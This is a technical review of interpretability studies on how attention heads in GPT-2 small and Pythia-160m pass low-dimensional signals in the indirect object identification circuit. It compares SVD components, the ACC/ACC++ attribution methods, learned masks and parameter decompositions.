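In one example, head 8.6 put 83% of its attention on a token with a score of 28.1 (about 3.5 after division by 8). About six slices produced this score, and the same six or so recurred across the prompts. The previous-token head 4.11 mostly used a single slice, while the duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad range, which makes sense for a head that has to check whether two tokens are identical. Mover head 9.9 used a larger set than 8.6, and 12 of its slices appeared in at least 100 firings.

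Franco and Crovella measured how much of each token lies along the 12 key directions, and the result cleanly separated names from other words. At least some of these 12 slices therefore help the mover head recognise names, which it has to do whichever name it should avoid, so the number of slices does not measure the inhibition channel's width.

The number of slices also depends on the reading head's set of directions. If an inhibition head writes along a line halfway between two query directions of 9.9, two slices respond even though the message is a single number. The slice count can therefore overstate the dimension of the written signal.

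With all 64 slices, many heads in the middle layers appeared to contribute to the queries of 9.9 and 10.0, and the inhibition heads didn't stand out. With the noisy slices discarded, 8.6 stood out for both movers, and 7.3 and 7.9 also appeared for 9.9. The result for 7.3 doesn't fit well with the scaling experiments of Merullo and colleagues, in which component 7.3.1 had little influence on 9.9. The discrepancy favours the idea that 7.3 spreads its signal over several components.

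Franco and Crovella don't single out the fourth inhibition head, 8.10, although it restored the most logit difference in Wang and colleagues' experiments. This is possibly because their method follows only positive contributions to the attended token's score. If 8.10 lowers John's score without changing Mary's, it shifts the mover head's attention toward Mary, but the method would miss this effect. Franco and Crovella acknowledge the restriction and observe that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not fire.

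The full trace starts from the three main mover heads and works backwards. Keeping only its most frequent connections leaves 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit that the trace could have reached. Franco and Crovella also found heads that the original circuit lacks, such as 2.8, which attends to the verb of giving and feeds 8.6. In layers 7 to 9, many parallel connections link 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and the movers, which fits the earlier finding that deleting one inhibition component has little effect.

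### Removing a signal from one connection

A trace shows which heads wrote along the right directions, but the model might not depend on what they wrote. To test this, Franco and Crovella took the part of an earlier head's output that lies along the kept query directions (or key directions, for signals at the attended token) and either subtracted it from the stream or added it a second time. They made the edit in two ways:

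- In a global edit, they changed the earlier head's output, so every later component could respond to the change.
- In a local edit, they changed only the input of one later head.

For nearly all the connections tested, subtracting the signal lowered the logit difference and doubling the signal raised it. Edits to connections with larger contributions usually had larger effects. The control applied the same edits along an equal number of slices chosen at random from those the method had discarded.

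The edits were small. The cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after a local edit was generally above 0.999, so the edit moved the stream sideways by less than about 4.5% of its length. These results complement the scaling experiments on inhibition heads, which made much larger changes. But a single edit can cover up to about 20 directions, so the results support a low-dimensional signal but don't show that it is one-dimensional.

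Mover head 9.6 is the main exception. Local edits that removed its incoming signals lowered its attention scores, as expected, but raised the logit of the correct name, and the more its attention fell, the more the logit rose. Global edits to the same connections lowered the logit as usual. Franco and Crovella suggest that 9.6 has a different role from the other movers. A change in a mover head's attention does not always predict the change in the model's answer, which is a problem for experiments that measure only attention.

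The size of an effect also depended on whether the edit was local or global. Some local edits had more effect than the corresponding global ones, presumably because later components changed the signal on the way. In other cases the global edit had more effect, which suggests that several later heads share the signal. The effect of removing two parallel connections together was often about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

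### Can the directions be fixed in advance?

Franco and Crovella learned of *Talking Heads* only after finishing their own study. They criticise *Talking Heads* because Merullo and colleagues chose one or two singular vectors by hand in each case and based most of their analysis on the composition score, which depends only on the weights. Franco and Crovella found that the singular vectors that matter depend on the input.

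Their best evidence comes from comparing cases where a head fires with cases where it doesn't. For each of the four heads they examined (3.0, 4.11, 8.6 and 9.9), a small, consistent set of slices accounts for the score when the head isn't firing, and this set is entirely different from the one the head uses when it fires. Choosing slices from firing cases alone would miss the ones that keep the head from attending.

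The criticism is weaker for a single task. Franco and Crovella report that the same slices recur across IOI prompts whenever a head fires, and fixed components were enough to steer the mover head's attention. The weights limit which directions two heads can use, and the prompt determines which of these matter, as component 8.3.0 showed. Fixed directions can therefore adequately describe one behaviour, but they are a poor basis for claims about what a head does in general.

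Franco and Crovella's alternative also has weaknesses, most of which they admit. The noise rule is probably too permissive, and they suggest using the recurring slices to improve it. The method doesn't look for alternative pathways or produce a minimal circuit. It also traces only heads that fire, which matters here because the inhibition heads' average attention to the second "John" is barely above the cut-off. On many prompts, the trace must therefore stop at an inhibition head without showing what that head picked up.

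### Scoring a word against its competitors

The more basic weakness is that the 2024 method explains one attention score, while the amount of attention a word receives depends on the scores of all the words. In 2025, Franco and Crovella proposed a new method in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, usually shortened to ACC. It looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that, if those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended to the word. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the same work, define the quantity they use as relative attention:

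```
relative attention(d, s) = score(d, s) − average score of all other tokens
```

This quantity is always positive when a token gets more than an equal share of the attention. Because it is a sum, it can be split among slices and earlier components in the same way as a score. The method first finds the smallest set of slices whose contributions add up to the total, and then the smallest set of earlier components whose contributions to those slices add up to it.

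*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses ACC++, a refinement of this method, to trace one circuit per prompt. ACC++ can be applied to the query of a mover head.

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with a high attention weight.
2. Split the residual stream at the attending token into what each earlier component wrote, including the MLPs and the embeddings.
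3. Project each of these pieces onto each of the head's 64 query directions. Every combination of one component and one direction is a candidate signal. For a head in layer 9, the earlier heads and MLPs alone give 117 × 64 = 7,488 candidates.
4. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the score of every token, not just the attended one.
5. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients. This technique increases all the scores from zero to their real values in small steps and adds up each candidate's influence along the way.
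6. Remove candidates from the top of the ranking until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

A separate search finds the signals on the key side. To build a whole circuit, the researchers start from the components that directly affect the model's answer and repeat the search for each head they reach.

The newer method changes two main things about ACC. ACC chose slices and components separately, so its signals could include directions along which a component wrote nothing important. It also used relative attention as a stand-in for the attention weight, which added components to the circuit that made no real difference.

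An example with invented numbers shows how the three methods treat inhibition. Suppose a prompt has 15 tokens, including "Mary" and "John", and two signals reach the mover head. After the division by 8, a name signal adds 4 to the score of each name, and an inhibition signal subtracts 3 from John's score. The other 13 tokens score 0, so Mary gets 78% of the attention.

| | Name signal | Inhibition signal |
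|---|---|---|
| Effect on Mary's own score (2024) | 4 | 0 |
| Effect on Mary's relative attention (ACC) | 3.71 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients on Mary's attention weight (ACC++) | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Mary's attention after removing the signal | 7% | 45% |

The 2024 method gives the inhibition signal no credit. ACC gives it about 5% of the total, because John is only one of the 14 competing tokens in the average. ACC++ gives it about 10%, because it accounts for John being a stronger competitor than the other tokens.

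However, ACC++ could miss inhibition signals. On IOI prompts, its search stops when attention falls below 2.5 divided by the number of tokens, or about 17% for 15 tokens. Removing the name signal takes Mary's attention down to 7%, so the search would stop without listing the inhibition signal. Removing only the inhibition signal would leave Mary with 45%, well above the threshold. The criterion concerns why the mover head attends to Mary more than to an ordinary word, while inhibition heads help explain why it attends to Mary rather than John. A real search has thousands of small candidates and removes many before it stops, and signals from inhibition heads do appear in the published traces, but the method doesn't guarantee finding all of them.

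### Smaller circuits and single directions

ACC++ finds much smaller circuits than the older method. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the average circuit shrank from 205 nodes to 85 and from 639 edges to 154, where each edge is a signal from one component to a later head. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLPs, so the 205 nodes must count some components more than once, presumably at different tokens. The smaller circuits match those of earlier studies about as well as the larger ones did. They are still larger than the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, but that circuit includes only heads and describes the average prompt.

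Most of the signals that ACC++ selects, on IOI and two other tasks, use a single direction of the reading head's QK matrix. Removing selected signals changed the model's performance on IOI, while removing random ones had a much weaker effect. These results are good evidence that pairs of heads communicate through narrow channels, and they don't rely on the composition score or on directions chosen by hand.

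It is less clear how narrow the mover head's whole input is. The search stops as soon as the attention weight falls below the threshold, so it counts roughly the fewest directions that must be removed to get there, and a signal could also use others. The writers may also use different directions, even if each connection uses only one. If heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 each wrote along a different query direction of 9.9, the mover would receive a three-dimensional input made up of one-dimensional signals.

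Franco and colleagues say they have no principled way to set the threshold. They plotted the attention weights, multiplied by the number of available tokens, and chose a point that separates most of the roughly even attention from a few unusually high weights. A lower threshold produces larger circuits, so the circuit sizes depend partly on this choice.

### Opposed signals for the two name orders

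Because ACC++ produces a circuit for every prompt, it can show whether the model handles all IOI prompts in the same way. Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 templates and two name orders, and traced those the model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a set of pairs of an edge and the singular direction it uses, and grouped circuits that shared many pairs.

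In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into one group for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, and template wording made no clear difference. The separation was weaker when the researchers recorded only which heads and MLPs took part. The circuits for the two name orders therefore seem to differ more in their connections and directions than in their components.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers took the most typical circuit from each group. For each head that appeared in both, they added up the signals arriving at its query in each circuit and took the cosine similarity between the two sums. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits, but the similarity for mover head 9.9 was negative, so its signals pointed in partly opposite directions. On the key side, the similarity for 9.9 was close to zero.

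A language model then described each signal from the texts where it is strongest. The typical BABA prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Inhibition head 8.6 attends to "Jack" and writes the matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. If this is right, head 8.6 works on this prompt at least partly by raising the correct name's score.

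On the typical ABBA prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name, Justin, comes first, so a mark for the second item can't identify it. The labels for this prompt refer to more general cues, such as words that complete a sequence or mirror an earlier element. Franco and colleagues conclude that the same mover head relies on different upstream mechanisms for the two name orders.

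The experiments on component 8.10.1, whose sign determines which name the mover avoids, suggest a simpler account, in which the inhibition heads may write along one fixed line in both cases and reverse only the sign. The evidence fits neither account perfectly.

The negative cosine similarity favours a sign flip. Two unrelated directions in the 64-dimensional space that a query can read would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.125 of zero, so a clearly negative value is unlikely for unrelated signals. If the signals for the two orders share a part of length *m* and have a part of length *h* that reverses, their cosine similarity is (*m*² − *h*²) / (*m*² + *h*²), which is negative only if the reversing part is larger. The arbitrary sign of singular vectors can't explain the result, because projecting a signal onto a direction gives the same vector whichever way the direction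 points.

Two other findings count against a pure sign flip. If a slice's query amount changes sign and the slice still favours the correct name, the key amount at that name must change sign too. The key-side signals would then also be opposed, but their similarity is near zero. The second finding is that the ABBA and BABA circuits form separate groups. The circuit descriptions record which directions a connection uses but not the sign, so the two circuits would have identical descriptions if only the sign differed.

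A third account would explain all of these results. Suppose that only the second name carries a mark that head 9.9 can read, with a value of 1, and that the first name has a value of 0. Writing +2 at the last token then raises the second name's score by 2, and writing −2 lowers it by 2. On BABA prompts, the positive signal makes 9.9 attend to the second name, which is correct. On ABBA prompts, the negative signal makes it attend less to the second name, so it attends to the first because of features that any name has. On this account, the query signals for the two orders are opposite, while the key signals differ without being opposite, because the correct name carries the mark only on BABA prompts. The circuits also contain different connections, because the heads that mark the correct name appear only for BABA.

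This account is an inference from the published results, and Franco and colleagues don't propose it. If it is right, the inhibition heads use one line with two signs, while the mover head's response depends on marks distributed unevenly between the names.

The labels don't distinguish between these accounts, because the labelling procedure ignores the sign of the query signal. It pairs each query signal with the key direction that matches it best, then searches ordinary text for places where the product of the amounts of the two is largest. Reversing the query signal also reverses the key direction, so the product and the search results stay the same. A different label for ABBA therefore means either that head 9.9 reads a different direction on those prompts or that the language model described similar texts in different words.

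The labels are also uncertain. For 63% of 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small, a second language model could use the label to tell texts where the signal was strongest from random texts better than chance. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations "suggestive but not conclusive". Many of the texts behind the "second item" label are computer code or formulas in which a "2" follows a "1" or a "y" follows an "x", which suggests that the signal concerns order in general and is not specific to names.

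The comparison at 9.9 also uses only one prompt per order, and the two prompts differ in names and wording. A better test would run both orders of the same sentence with the same names, and record the signed amount along each of the mover's query directions for all 3,000 prompts. The query side has one channel if the same directions appear with opposite signs, and two if the large amounts fall on different directions.

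ACC++ leaves part of the mechanism untraced because it doesn't follow signals back through MLPs. On the ABBA prompt, five MLPs and head 0.8 mark "Justin" with a signal labelled as a proper noun, which helps heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend to it. The trace doesn't show which earlier components caused the MLPs to write this signal.

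## Evidence from learned decompositions of the same heads

Most of the evidence for a narrow channel rests on the singular value decomposition (SVD). Merullo and colleagues used it to split what the inhibition heads write, and Franco and Crovella used it to split what the mover heads read. But every matrix has an SVD, so finding these pieces doesn't show that the model uses them. The SVD also makes a head's write directions perpendicular to each other, and likewise its read directions, and returns at most 64 of each. Training doesn't require a head's messages to fit that pattern.

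A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a head writes one unit along (1, 0) when it reads feature A, and one unit along (0.6, 0.8) when it reads feature B. The two write directions are about 53 degrees apart, so the SVD can't return them. It returns these components instead:

| Component | Strength | Reads | Writes along |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | A plus B | (0.89, 0.45) |
| 1 | 0.63 | A minus B | (0.45, −0.89) |

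Neither component is one of the messages. When only A is present, component 0 writes (0.8, 0.4) and component 1 writes (0.2, −0.4), which add up to (1, 0). Deleting component 0 would damage both messages. If the head sent a third message in the same plane, the SVD would still return two components.

The earlier interventions don't rule out a mixture for the inhibition heads. A mixture would overlap with the real message, so scaling it or swapping it between prompts would still change the mover head's attention.

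### When singular vectors match features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when a head's singular vectors should coincide with features, meaning directions in the residual stream that represent some property of a token. They built a toy model in which they could see both, with 20 features in 10 dimensions. Each token is a sum of the features it contains. The model has to recover each token's features from its stored vector, and its single attention head has to attend when the query token contains feature 0 and the key token contains feature 1. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's QK matrix together.

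Without the head, the features formed 10 pairs, one per dimension, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. With the head, features 0 and 1 became perpendicular to all the others. The QK matrix had one large singular value, and its query and key directions matched features 0 and 1. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to recognise 20 pairs of features, with target scores falling from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last. Every pair had its own slice, and the strengths of the slices followed the targets.

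The researchers also proved a result for the case of a single pair. After training, the QK matrix has rank one, and its query direction is:

```
query direction ∝ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹ x1
```

Here *x1* is the feature that the head detects, and the columns of X are all the features that can appear in the query token. If the features spread evenly in all directions, X Xᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the query direction is *x1*. Otherwise the query direction tilts away from features that resemble *x1*. With features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a head that detects the first learns the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to the second and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first.

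A slice can therefore detect a signal very well without pointing in the same direction as the signal. If this happens in GPT-2 small, the direction in which head 8.6 writes its signal need not match any single query direction of head 9.9, even if 9.9 has a slice dedicated to reading that signal.

Two further theorems cover less ideal cases. In the first, the features overlap slightly, and alignment still holds approximately. In the second, the QK matrix is fixed but the features can move, and a penalty on interference makes the features perpendicular. This lets several features match several singular vectors at once.

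It is uncertain whether these conditions hold in GPT-2 small. The toy model has one head, and the features it uses have enough room to become perpendicular to the rest. In GPT-2 small, the heads together have 12 times as many query directions as the residual stream has dimensions. The features that one mover head reads may be perpendicular to each other, but they can't all be perpendicular to everything that other heads read. The different target scores also matter, because if two perpendicular pairs of features were equally important to a head, their singular values would be equal, and the SVD could return any rotation of the two.

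The theorems also concern the QK matrix, which a head uses to read from the residual stream. Components such as 8.6.2 come from an OV matrix, so the argument supports the slices of a mover head more directly than the components of an inhibition head.

Nobody can observe a real model's features directly, so the researchers tested a consequence of alignment. If slices match features and a token contains only a few features that interest the head, a few slices should account for the attention score. They found this in GPT-2 and Pythia, as Franco and Crovella had on IOI prompts. This doesn't establish alignment, though, because the two-message example also produces a short sum without it. The result fits a weaker claim, which Franco and colleagues also allow for, that a feature may lie in a small subspace spanned by a few singular vectors.

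The signal labels from the ACC++ study give some indirect support for the stronger claim. Franco and colleagues report that the language model checking these labels reached a median accuracy of 0.70 in GPT-2 small. Earlier work reported 0.76 on the same kind of test for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. Although the two figures come from different studies, the singular directions, which were not trained to be meaningful, scored fairly close to the trained features.

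### Learning which directions to keep

*Beyond Components* accepts the singular directions as given and learns which of them GPT-2 small needs for a task. The researchers decomposed every QK and OV matrix and both matrices of every MLP. They gave each direction a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies its strength, froze the model's weights, and trained the masks on 1,000 IOI prompts to minimise:

```
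loss = KL(original predictions || masked predictions) + λ × sum of the masks
```

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the masked model's probabilities for the next word are from the original ones. The second adds a small penalty for every direction kept. In the OV and MLP matrices, a direction with a low mask carries the value it would have on an altered prompt with a different answer. It isn't simply removed, because later layers can depend on a head's typical output. In the QK matrices, a low mask only scales the direction down, because two sets of attention scores inside one head would interfere with each other.

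The masks removed 91.3% of the directions, and the divergence from the original model was 0.21. Accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but they only compared the two names. The baseline is probably lower here because the right name had to score higher than every other word. The masked model is a fair approximation of the original, but the two models apparently chose the same word on only 77% of the prompts (the "exact match").

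The remaining 9% amounts to about 3,200 directions across the whole model, since the sizes of GPT-2 small's matrices imply a total of about 37,000. Some of the 3,200 must contribute very little, because the count includes any direction with a mask above 0.01. Keeping the strongest directions or a random selection gave a much worse match, which agrees with the earlier finding that a component's strength is a poor guide to its role in inhibition.

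Heads outside the known IOI circuit got masks close to zero, while the mover, backup mover and inhibition heads each had high masks on several directions. The researchers plot the masks but don't count the directions kept in each inhibition head. Several directions per head is hard to reconcile with one component per head, but it is consistent with the loss of inhibition in the keep-one test. The masks must also preserve the model's entire prediction, so some of the surviving directions may serve other heads or the output rather than the movers' queries.

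The researchers looked most closely at the slices of three mover heads. Unlike elsewhere in this account, the numbering here starts at one.

| Head | Slice | What it does on IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 1st | Favours the first token of the prompt |
| 9.6 | 7th | Raises the scores of names and lowers those of verbs |
| 9.6 | 28th | Raises the scores of names, often more for a first mention |
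| 9.9 | 16th | Scores a second mention 2.31 points below the first |
| 9.9 | 51st | Favours names, especially early ones |
| 10.0 | 20th | Scores the correct name higher in 54–59% of cases |

These slices show one head performing several functions, and the ones that pick out names are consistent with the 12 recurring slices that Franco and Crovella found in 9.9. None of them is clearly the inhibition channel. The 16th slice of 9.9 has the closest description, and the researchers compare it to what the inhibition heads do. But the signal from those heads determines whether 9.9 attends to "Mary" or the *first* "John", while this slice shifts attention away from the second "John".

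The 20th slice of 10.0 favours the correct name only slightly more often than chance. The researchers consider this close to the model's success rate on the task, which is hard to reconcile with the 79% in their own results.

They did test singular directions causally on a different task, in which the model completes a sentence about David or Mary with "he" or "she". They replaced each prompt's strength along the OV directions that distinguish the two cases with the average strength from prompts of the other gender. At natural strength, this turned 83.5% of the model's "he" answers into "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" answers into "he". Both figures reached 100% when they multiplied the strengths by five. A few singular directions can therefore control an answer, though changing "she" to "he" usually required considerable amplification. These directions act on the predicted word, so the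 test doesn't cover messages from one head to the query of another.

In the same task, the strongest component of head 11.7 writes towards "her" and "herself", but its mask was nearly zero. It is a counterpart to component 8.3.0, which had the best composition score but almost no effect. Head 11.7 writes almost the same amount along its strongest component for both genders (0.755 for "he" prompts and 0.774 for "she" prompts), so the component carries almost no information about which pronoun is correct.

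Masks can't show whether singular vectors are the right units, because they can only keep or drop directions that the SVD has already chosen. In the two-message example, a mask that had to preserve message A alone would need both components, so one message would be counted as two directions. The researchers list this among their limitations and suggest letting the directions move slightly during training.

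### Learning new pieces

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, used a learned decomposition instead of the SVD. For each of 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small, they learned 6,144 rank-one pieces, each with its own read and write direction. The pieces may overlap, and each has a gate that is either on or off at a given token, with an average of 32 on per matrix.

This method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition, has two training goals. The active pieces must together reproduce the matrix's output, and the features that open the gates must be enough to rebuild the residual stream. The second goal ties every piece to a feature of the activations, which helps to choose among the many possible ways to split the matrix.

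All 12 heads in a layer share one output matrix, so its pieces don't belong to single heads the way components do. "Piece 223 of head 8.6" means piece 223 of layer 8's output matrix, counting only the input from head 8.6. Piece numbers are labels and don't indicate strength.

General quality checks on GPT-2 small gave mixed results. A language model was shown five text examples, four of which activated the same piece, and it picked the odd one out 68% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers deleted the pieces most closely tied to a chosen feature, only 4% of the resulting change was in that feature, about three times as much as for random pieces. Both checks used a separate decomposition of an MLP matrix in the first layer, so they don't directly measure the quality of the pieces of layer 8's output matrix.

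To find out which pieces communicate, Cao and colleagues define an interaction score for a writing piece *c1* and a reading piece *c2*:

```
interaction(c1, c2) = average over tokens of [ gate(c2) × amount written by c1 ]
                      × ( write direction of c1 · read direction of c2 )
```

The last factor is the overlap that the composition score also measures. The first factor, which the composition score lacks, measures how much the earlier piece writes at the tokens where the later piece is active, so a strong connection that the model never uses gets a low score.

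Averaging over prompts can hide a channel in this circuit. Suppose a piece writes +2 when the mover should avoid one name and −2 when it should avoid the other. Over an even mixture of prompts, the average is 0, so the score misses the channel even though it works every time. The IOI analysis used a single-token version of the score on one prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where nothing can cancel. But a single prompt can't show whether the signal reverses when the names change places.

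### What head 8.6 sends

On this prompt, the pieces recover much of the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, although training used no information about it. Duplicate-token head 3.0 writes a piece for repeated names, and induction head 5.5 writes one for names that induction can predict. Both are among the main inputs to two value pieces of head 8.6 that respond to names, especially repeated ones. Deleting one query piece and one key piece from the weights of 8.6 removed most of its attention to the second "John".

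Four pieces of head 8.6's output matrix matter for what it writes at "to". The researchers ranked pieces by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each piece affects the logit difference. They then checked which pieces feed the query pieces that matter most in mover head 9.6 and negative mover head 11.10.

| Piece | What it writes | Rank by effect on the answer | Feeds the queries of 9.6 and 11.10 |
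|---|---|---|---|
| 919 | Promotes female pronouns | 1 | No |
| 260 | Promotes male pronouns | 6 | Yes |
| 6080 | The next token is a name | 10 | Yes |
| 223 | Suppresses certain names | Not given | Yes |

The same three pieces are the strongest inputs from 8.6 to both heads. This suggests, as Franco and Crovella's edits did, that 8.6 sends one set of signals that several later heads read. Piece 919 has the largest estimated effect on the answer but contributes little to either query. It may favour "Mary" more directly, by making words associated with women more likely, though Cao and colleagues did not investigate why it contributes so little to the movers' queries.

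They chose 9.6 as their example of a mover head and did not analyse 9.9. They expect other movers to work similarly, but Franco and Crovella had found that 9.6 responded to edits differently from the other movers, so 9.9 may not read the same three pieces.

All four descriptions are about names and gender, and none mentions order, even though order was the main part of the signal in the earlier experiments.

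Part of this may be due to the prompt. Mary and John differ in gender, so a signal that favours women or men is enough to separate them, but it would not separate Mary from Susan. The descriptions also depend on the texts in which a piece is active and the words it promotes, so a piece could push the mover towards the first name on IOI prompts even though it is labelled only with male pronouns. Repeating the analysis with two names of the same gender, in both orders, would show which of these pieces belong to the inhibition signal. The researchers mention the three-name prompts of Wang and colleagues as a test they have not yet run.

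The link between heads 8.6 and 9.6 is also less well tested than the pieces inside each head. Deleting query and key pieces from 9.6 shifted its attention away from "Mary", but the evidence for the link comes from the contribution scores, which leave out the normalisation before layer 9. Deleting pieces 223, 260 and 6080 from layer 8 and measuring the attention of 9.6 would test the link directly.

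### How many signals one head can send

All of these methods find that only a few directions are active for a given head on a given prompt. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because each method favours that result. ACC++ stops at the smallest set of signals that breaks the attention, mask training penalizes every direction kept, and Cao and colleagues fixed the average number of active pieces at 32. How well the sparse versions work matters more, and there the evidence is moderate. A masked model still gives the same answer about three times out of four, and deleting a few pieces changes where a head attends.

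The SVD allows at most 64 signals per head, while layer 8's output matrix has 6,144 learned pieces for its 12 heads, or 512 per head if they were shared equally. These counts are compatible because a head's output lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, which can contain any number of overlapping directions. Overlap does little harm if only a few signals are on at once. A signal that identifies one of a hundred names would have to use overlapping directions, since 64 dimensions can't hold a hundred perpendicular ones.

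The counts are also in different units. A single line whose sign determines which of two names the mover head avoids is one component in the SVD. A method with on/off gates may well learn two pieces, one for each sign, because the two signs occur on different prompts. The number of pieces can therefore exceed the number of dimensions they use, and the claim about a narrow channel concerns the number of dimensions.

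Cao and colleagues don't report the angles between the write directions of head 8.6's pieces 223, 260 and 6080, or between those directions and the write direction of 8.6.2. A short calculation of these angles, within the part of the stream that the movers' queries read, would show whether the pieces share a channel. If all three directions lie close to that of 8.6.2, the pieces are three descriptions of one channel. If they point in clearly different directions, head 8.6 sends the movers a signal with up to three dimensions, and 8.6.2 is only the part of it that stands out in the weights.

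## Evidence from other models, training checkpoints and ordinary text

Nearly all the evidence about single directions in this circuit comes from running GPT-2 small on prompts that researchers wrote for the purpose. To see whether the channel exists in another model, Merullo and colleagues studied Pythia-160m, a model about the size of GPT-2 small whose developers also published checkpoints from throughout training.

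### One head and one component in Pythia-160m

Path patching on IOI prompts gave evidence of one inhibition head in Pythia-160m, head 6.6, which acts on mover head 9.5. Component 6.6.2 dominates the inhibition signal, although it is only the third-strongest component of its head, like 8.6.2 in GPT-2 small.

Merullo and colleagues don't describe how they identified component 6.6.2 in Pythia. In GPT-2 small they used both composition scores and deletions, but they say they can't calculate query composition scores for models with rotary position embeddings, such as Pythia. They therefore most likely found 6.6.2 by running the model with components removed. If so, the Pythia result repeats the finding that one component accounts for most of the effect, but not the finding that this component can be identified from the weights.

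The weights did show that an induction head, 4.11, composes strongly with 6.6.2 through its values. Rotary embeddings don't affect this score because they act only on queries and keys. (Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small is an unrelated previous-token head.) Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They also found that the inhibition heads of Pythia-160m get their information from induction heads. The Pythia-160m circuit has no duplicate-token heads, although the larger Pythia models do use them.

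They also found that copy suppression heads, which lower the score of words that the model already expects and that have appeared before, work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia. In Pythia, these heads lower the score of the repeated name without using the inhibition heads' signal. Pythia therefore has a second way of avoiding the wrong name, which may be why path patching found only one inhibition head.

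### Why rotary positions block the score

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token once, at the start, and each head then applies the same QK matrix wherever the tokens are. A model with rotary embeddings instead rotates the query and the key inside every head, by angles that grow with the token's position. The score between the attending token *d* and an earlier token *s* becomes:

```
score(d, s) = x_d · Q · R(d − s) · Kᵀ · x_s
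```

Q and K are the query and key weights, and R(d − s) is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The head applies one 768 by 768 matrix to tokens three places apart and a different one to tokens twelve places apart, so there is no single QK matrix to put into the composition score. Merullo and colleagues attribute this to "non-linearities" between query and key, but the formula is linear at any fixed distance.

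A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a head has two-dimensional queries and keys, Q leaves its input unchanged, and Kᵀ multiplies the first entry by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. An earlier component that writes along (1, 0) has a composition score of 3/√10, or about 0.95, at distance zero. At a distance where the rotation is a quarter turn, its score is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

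Merullo and colleagues suggested scoring components against the query and key weights separately, but did not try it. This would work exactly for queries, because a rotation doesn't change the length of a vector. In the example, the component's score against Q alone is 1/√2, or 0.71, at every distance. But such a score ignores the keys, so it shows that a component changes the query without showing that the change affects the query's match with any token's key.

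### Moving the rotation into the tokens

Franco and colleagues found a way to keep a single QK matrix per head while developing ACC++, their method for tracing the signals behind one attention weight. The earlier version, ACC, had needed a separate matrix for each relative position. ACC++ applies the rotation to the tokens before they reach the head:

```
M_d = Q · R(d) · Q⁺
M_s = (Kᵀ)⁺ · R(s)ᵀ · Kᵀ
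score(d, s) = (x_d · M_d) · QKᵀ · (M_s · x_s)
```

1. Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Q, a matrix that undoes it. If the 64 columns of Q are independent, Q⁺ · Q is the identity matrix.
2. M_d · Q is therefore Q · R(d), so rotating the token first produces the same query as rotating inside the head.
3. The same argument holds for the key, and the two rotations combine into R(d − s) as before.

The method relies on Q and K being well-conditioned, meaning that no direction is so weak that undoing the matrix becomes numerically unreliable. Franco and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and Google's Gemma-2 2B, and found that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value was always below 1,000. Pythia's heads also have constant offsets, which can be moved into the tokens in a similar way.

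ACC++ then needs only one SVD per head, but the formulas imply that composition scores would still depend on position. A component's write direction *v* reaches the fixed matrix as *v* · M_d, which changes with the position of the attending token. A search of the weights would therefore produce one score per position, and researchers would have to choose between averaging the scores and taking the largest.

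The formulas also imply that the slices a head uses depend on the tokens' positions in the prompt. In the two-number example, a token with the stream (1, 0) attends to itself with a score of 3 at any position. The whole score passes through the first slice at position zero and through the second a quarter turn later.

This complicates one of the main findings about Pythia. Franco and colleagues grouped the IOI circuits of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m by the connections and slices they use. The GPT-2 circuits split by the order of the names, but the Pythia circuits formed many small groups that follow the wording of the template. Some of this grouping could come from the rotation, because templates differ in length, so the final "to" appears at different positions and the same message could show up in different slices. Franco and colleagues report that the templates separate better when they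 record slices than when they record only heads, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

At least one difference between templates is real, because "commuting to the station" puts an extra "to" in the prompt and the model uses head 4.5 an additional time to mark the second "to" as the word before the recipient. Comparing templates with the same number of tokens would show how much of the grouping remains.

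The missing split by name order is easier to interpret, because swapping the two names hardly changes the length of a prompt. We would expect no split if head 6.6 wrote along a single line and only reversed the sign when the order changed, since the circuit descriptions ignore signs. Franco and colleagues don't draw this connection, and a circuit that relied on the names themselves could also show no split. In Gemma-2 2B, prompts neither split cleanly by order nor grouped clearly by wording. In the multilingual model mGPT, prompts in four languages did split by order, then grouped by language within each order. GPT-2 small and mGPT learn a vector for each absolute position, while Pythia and Gemma use rotary embeddings, but four models are too few to say whether this explains why only some of them split by order.

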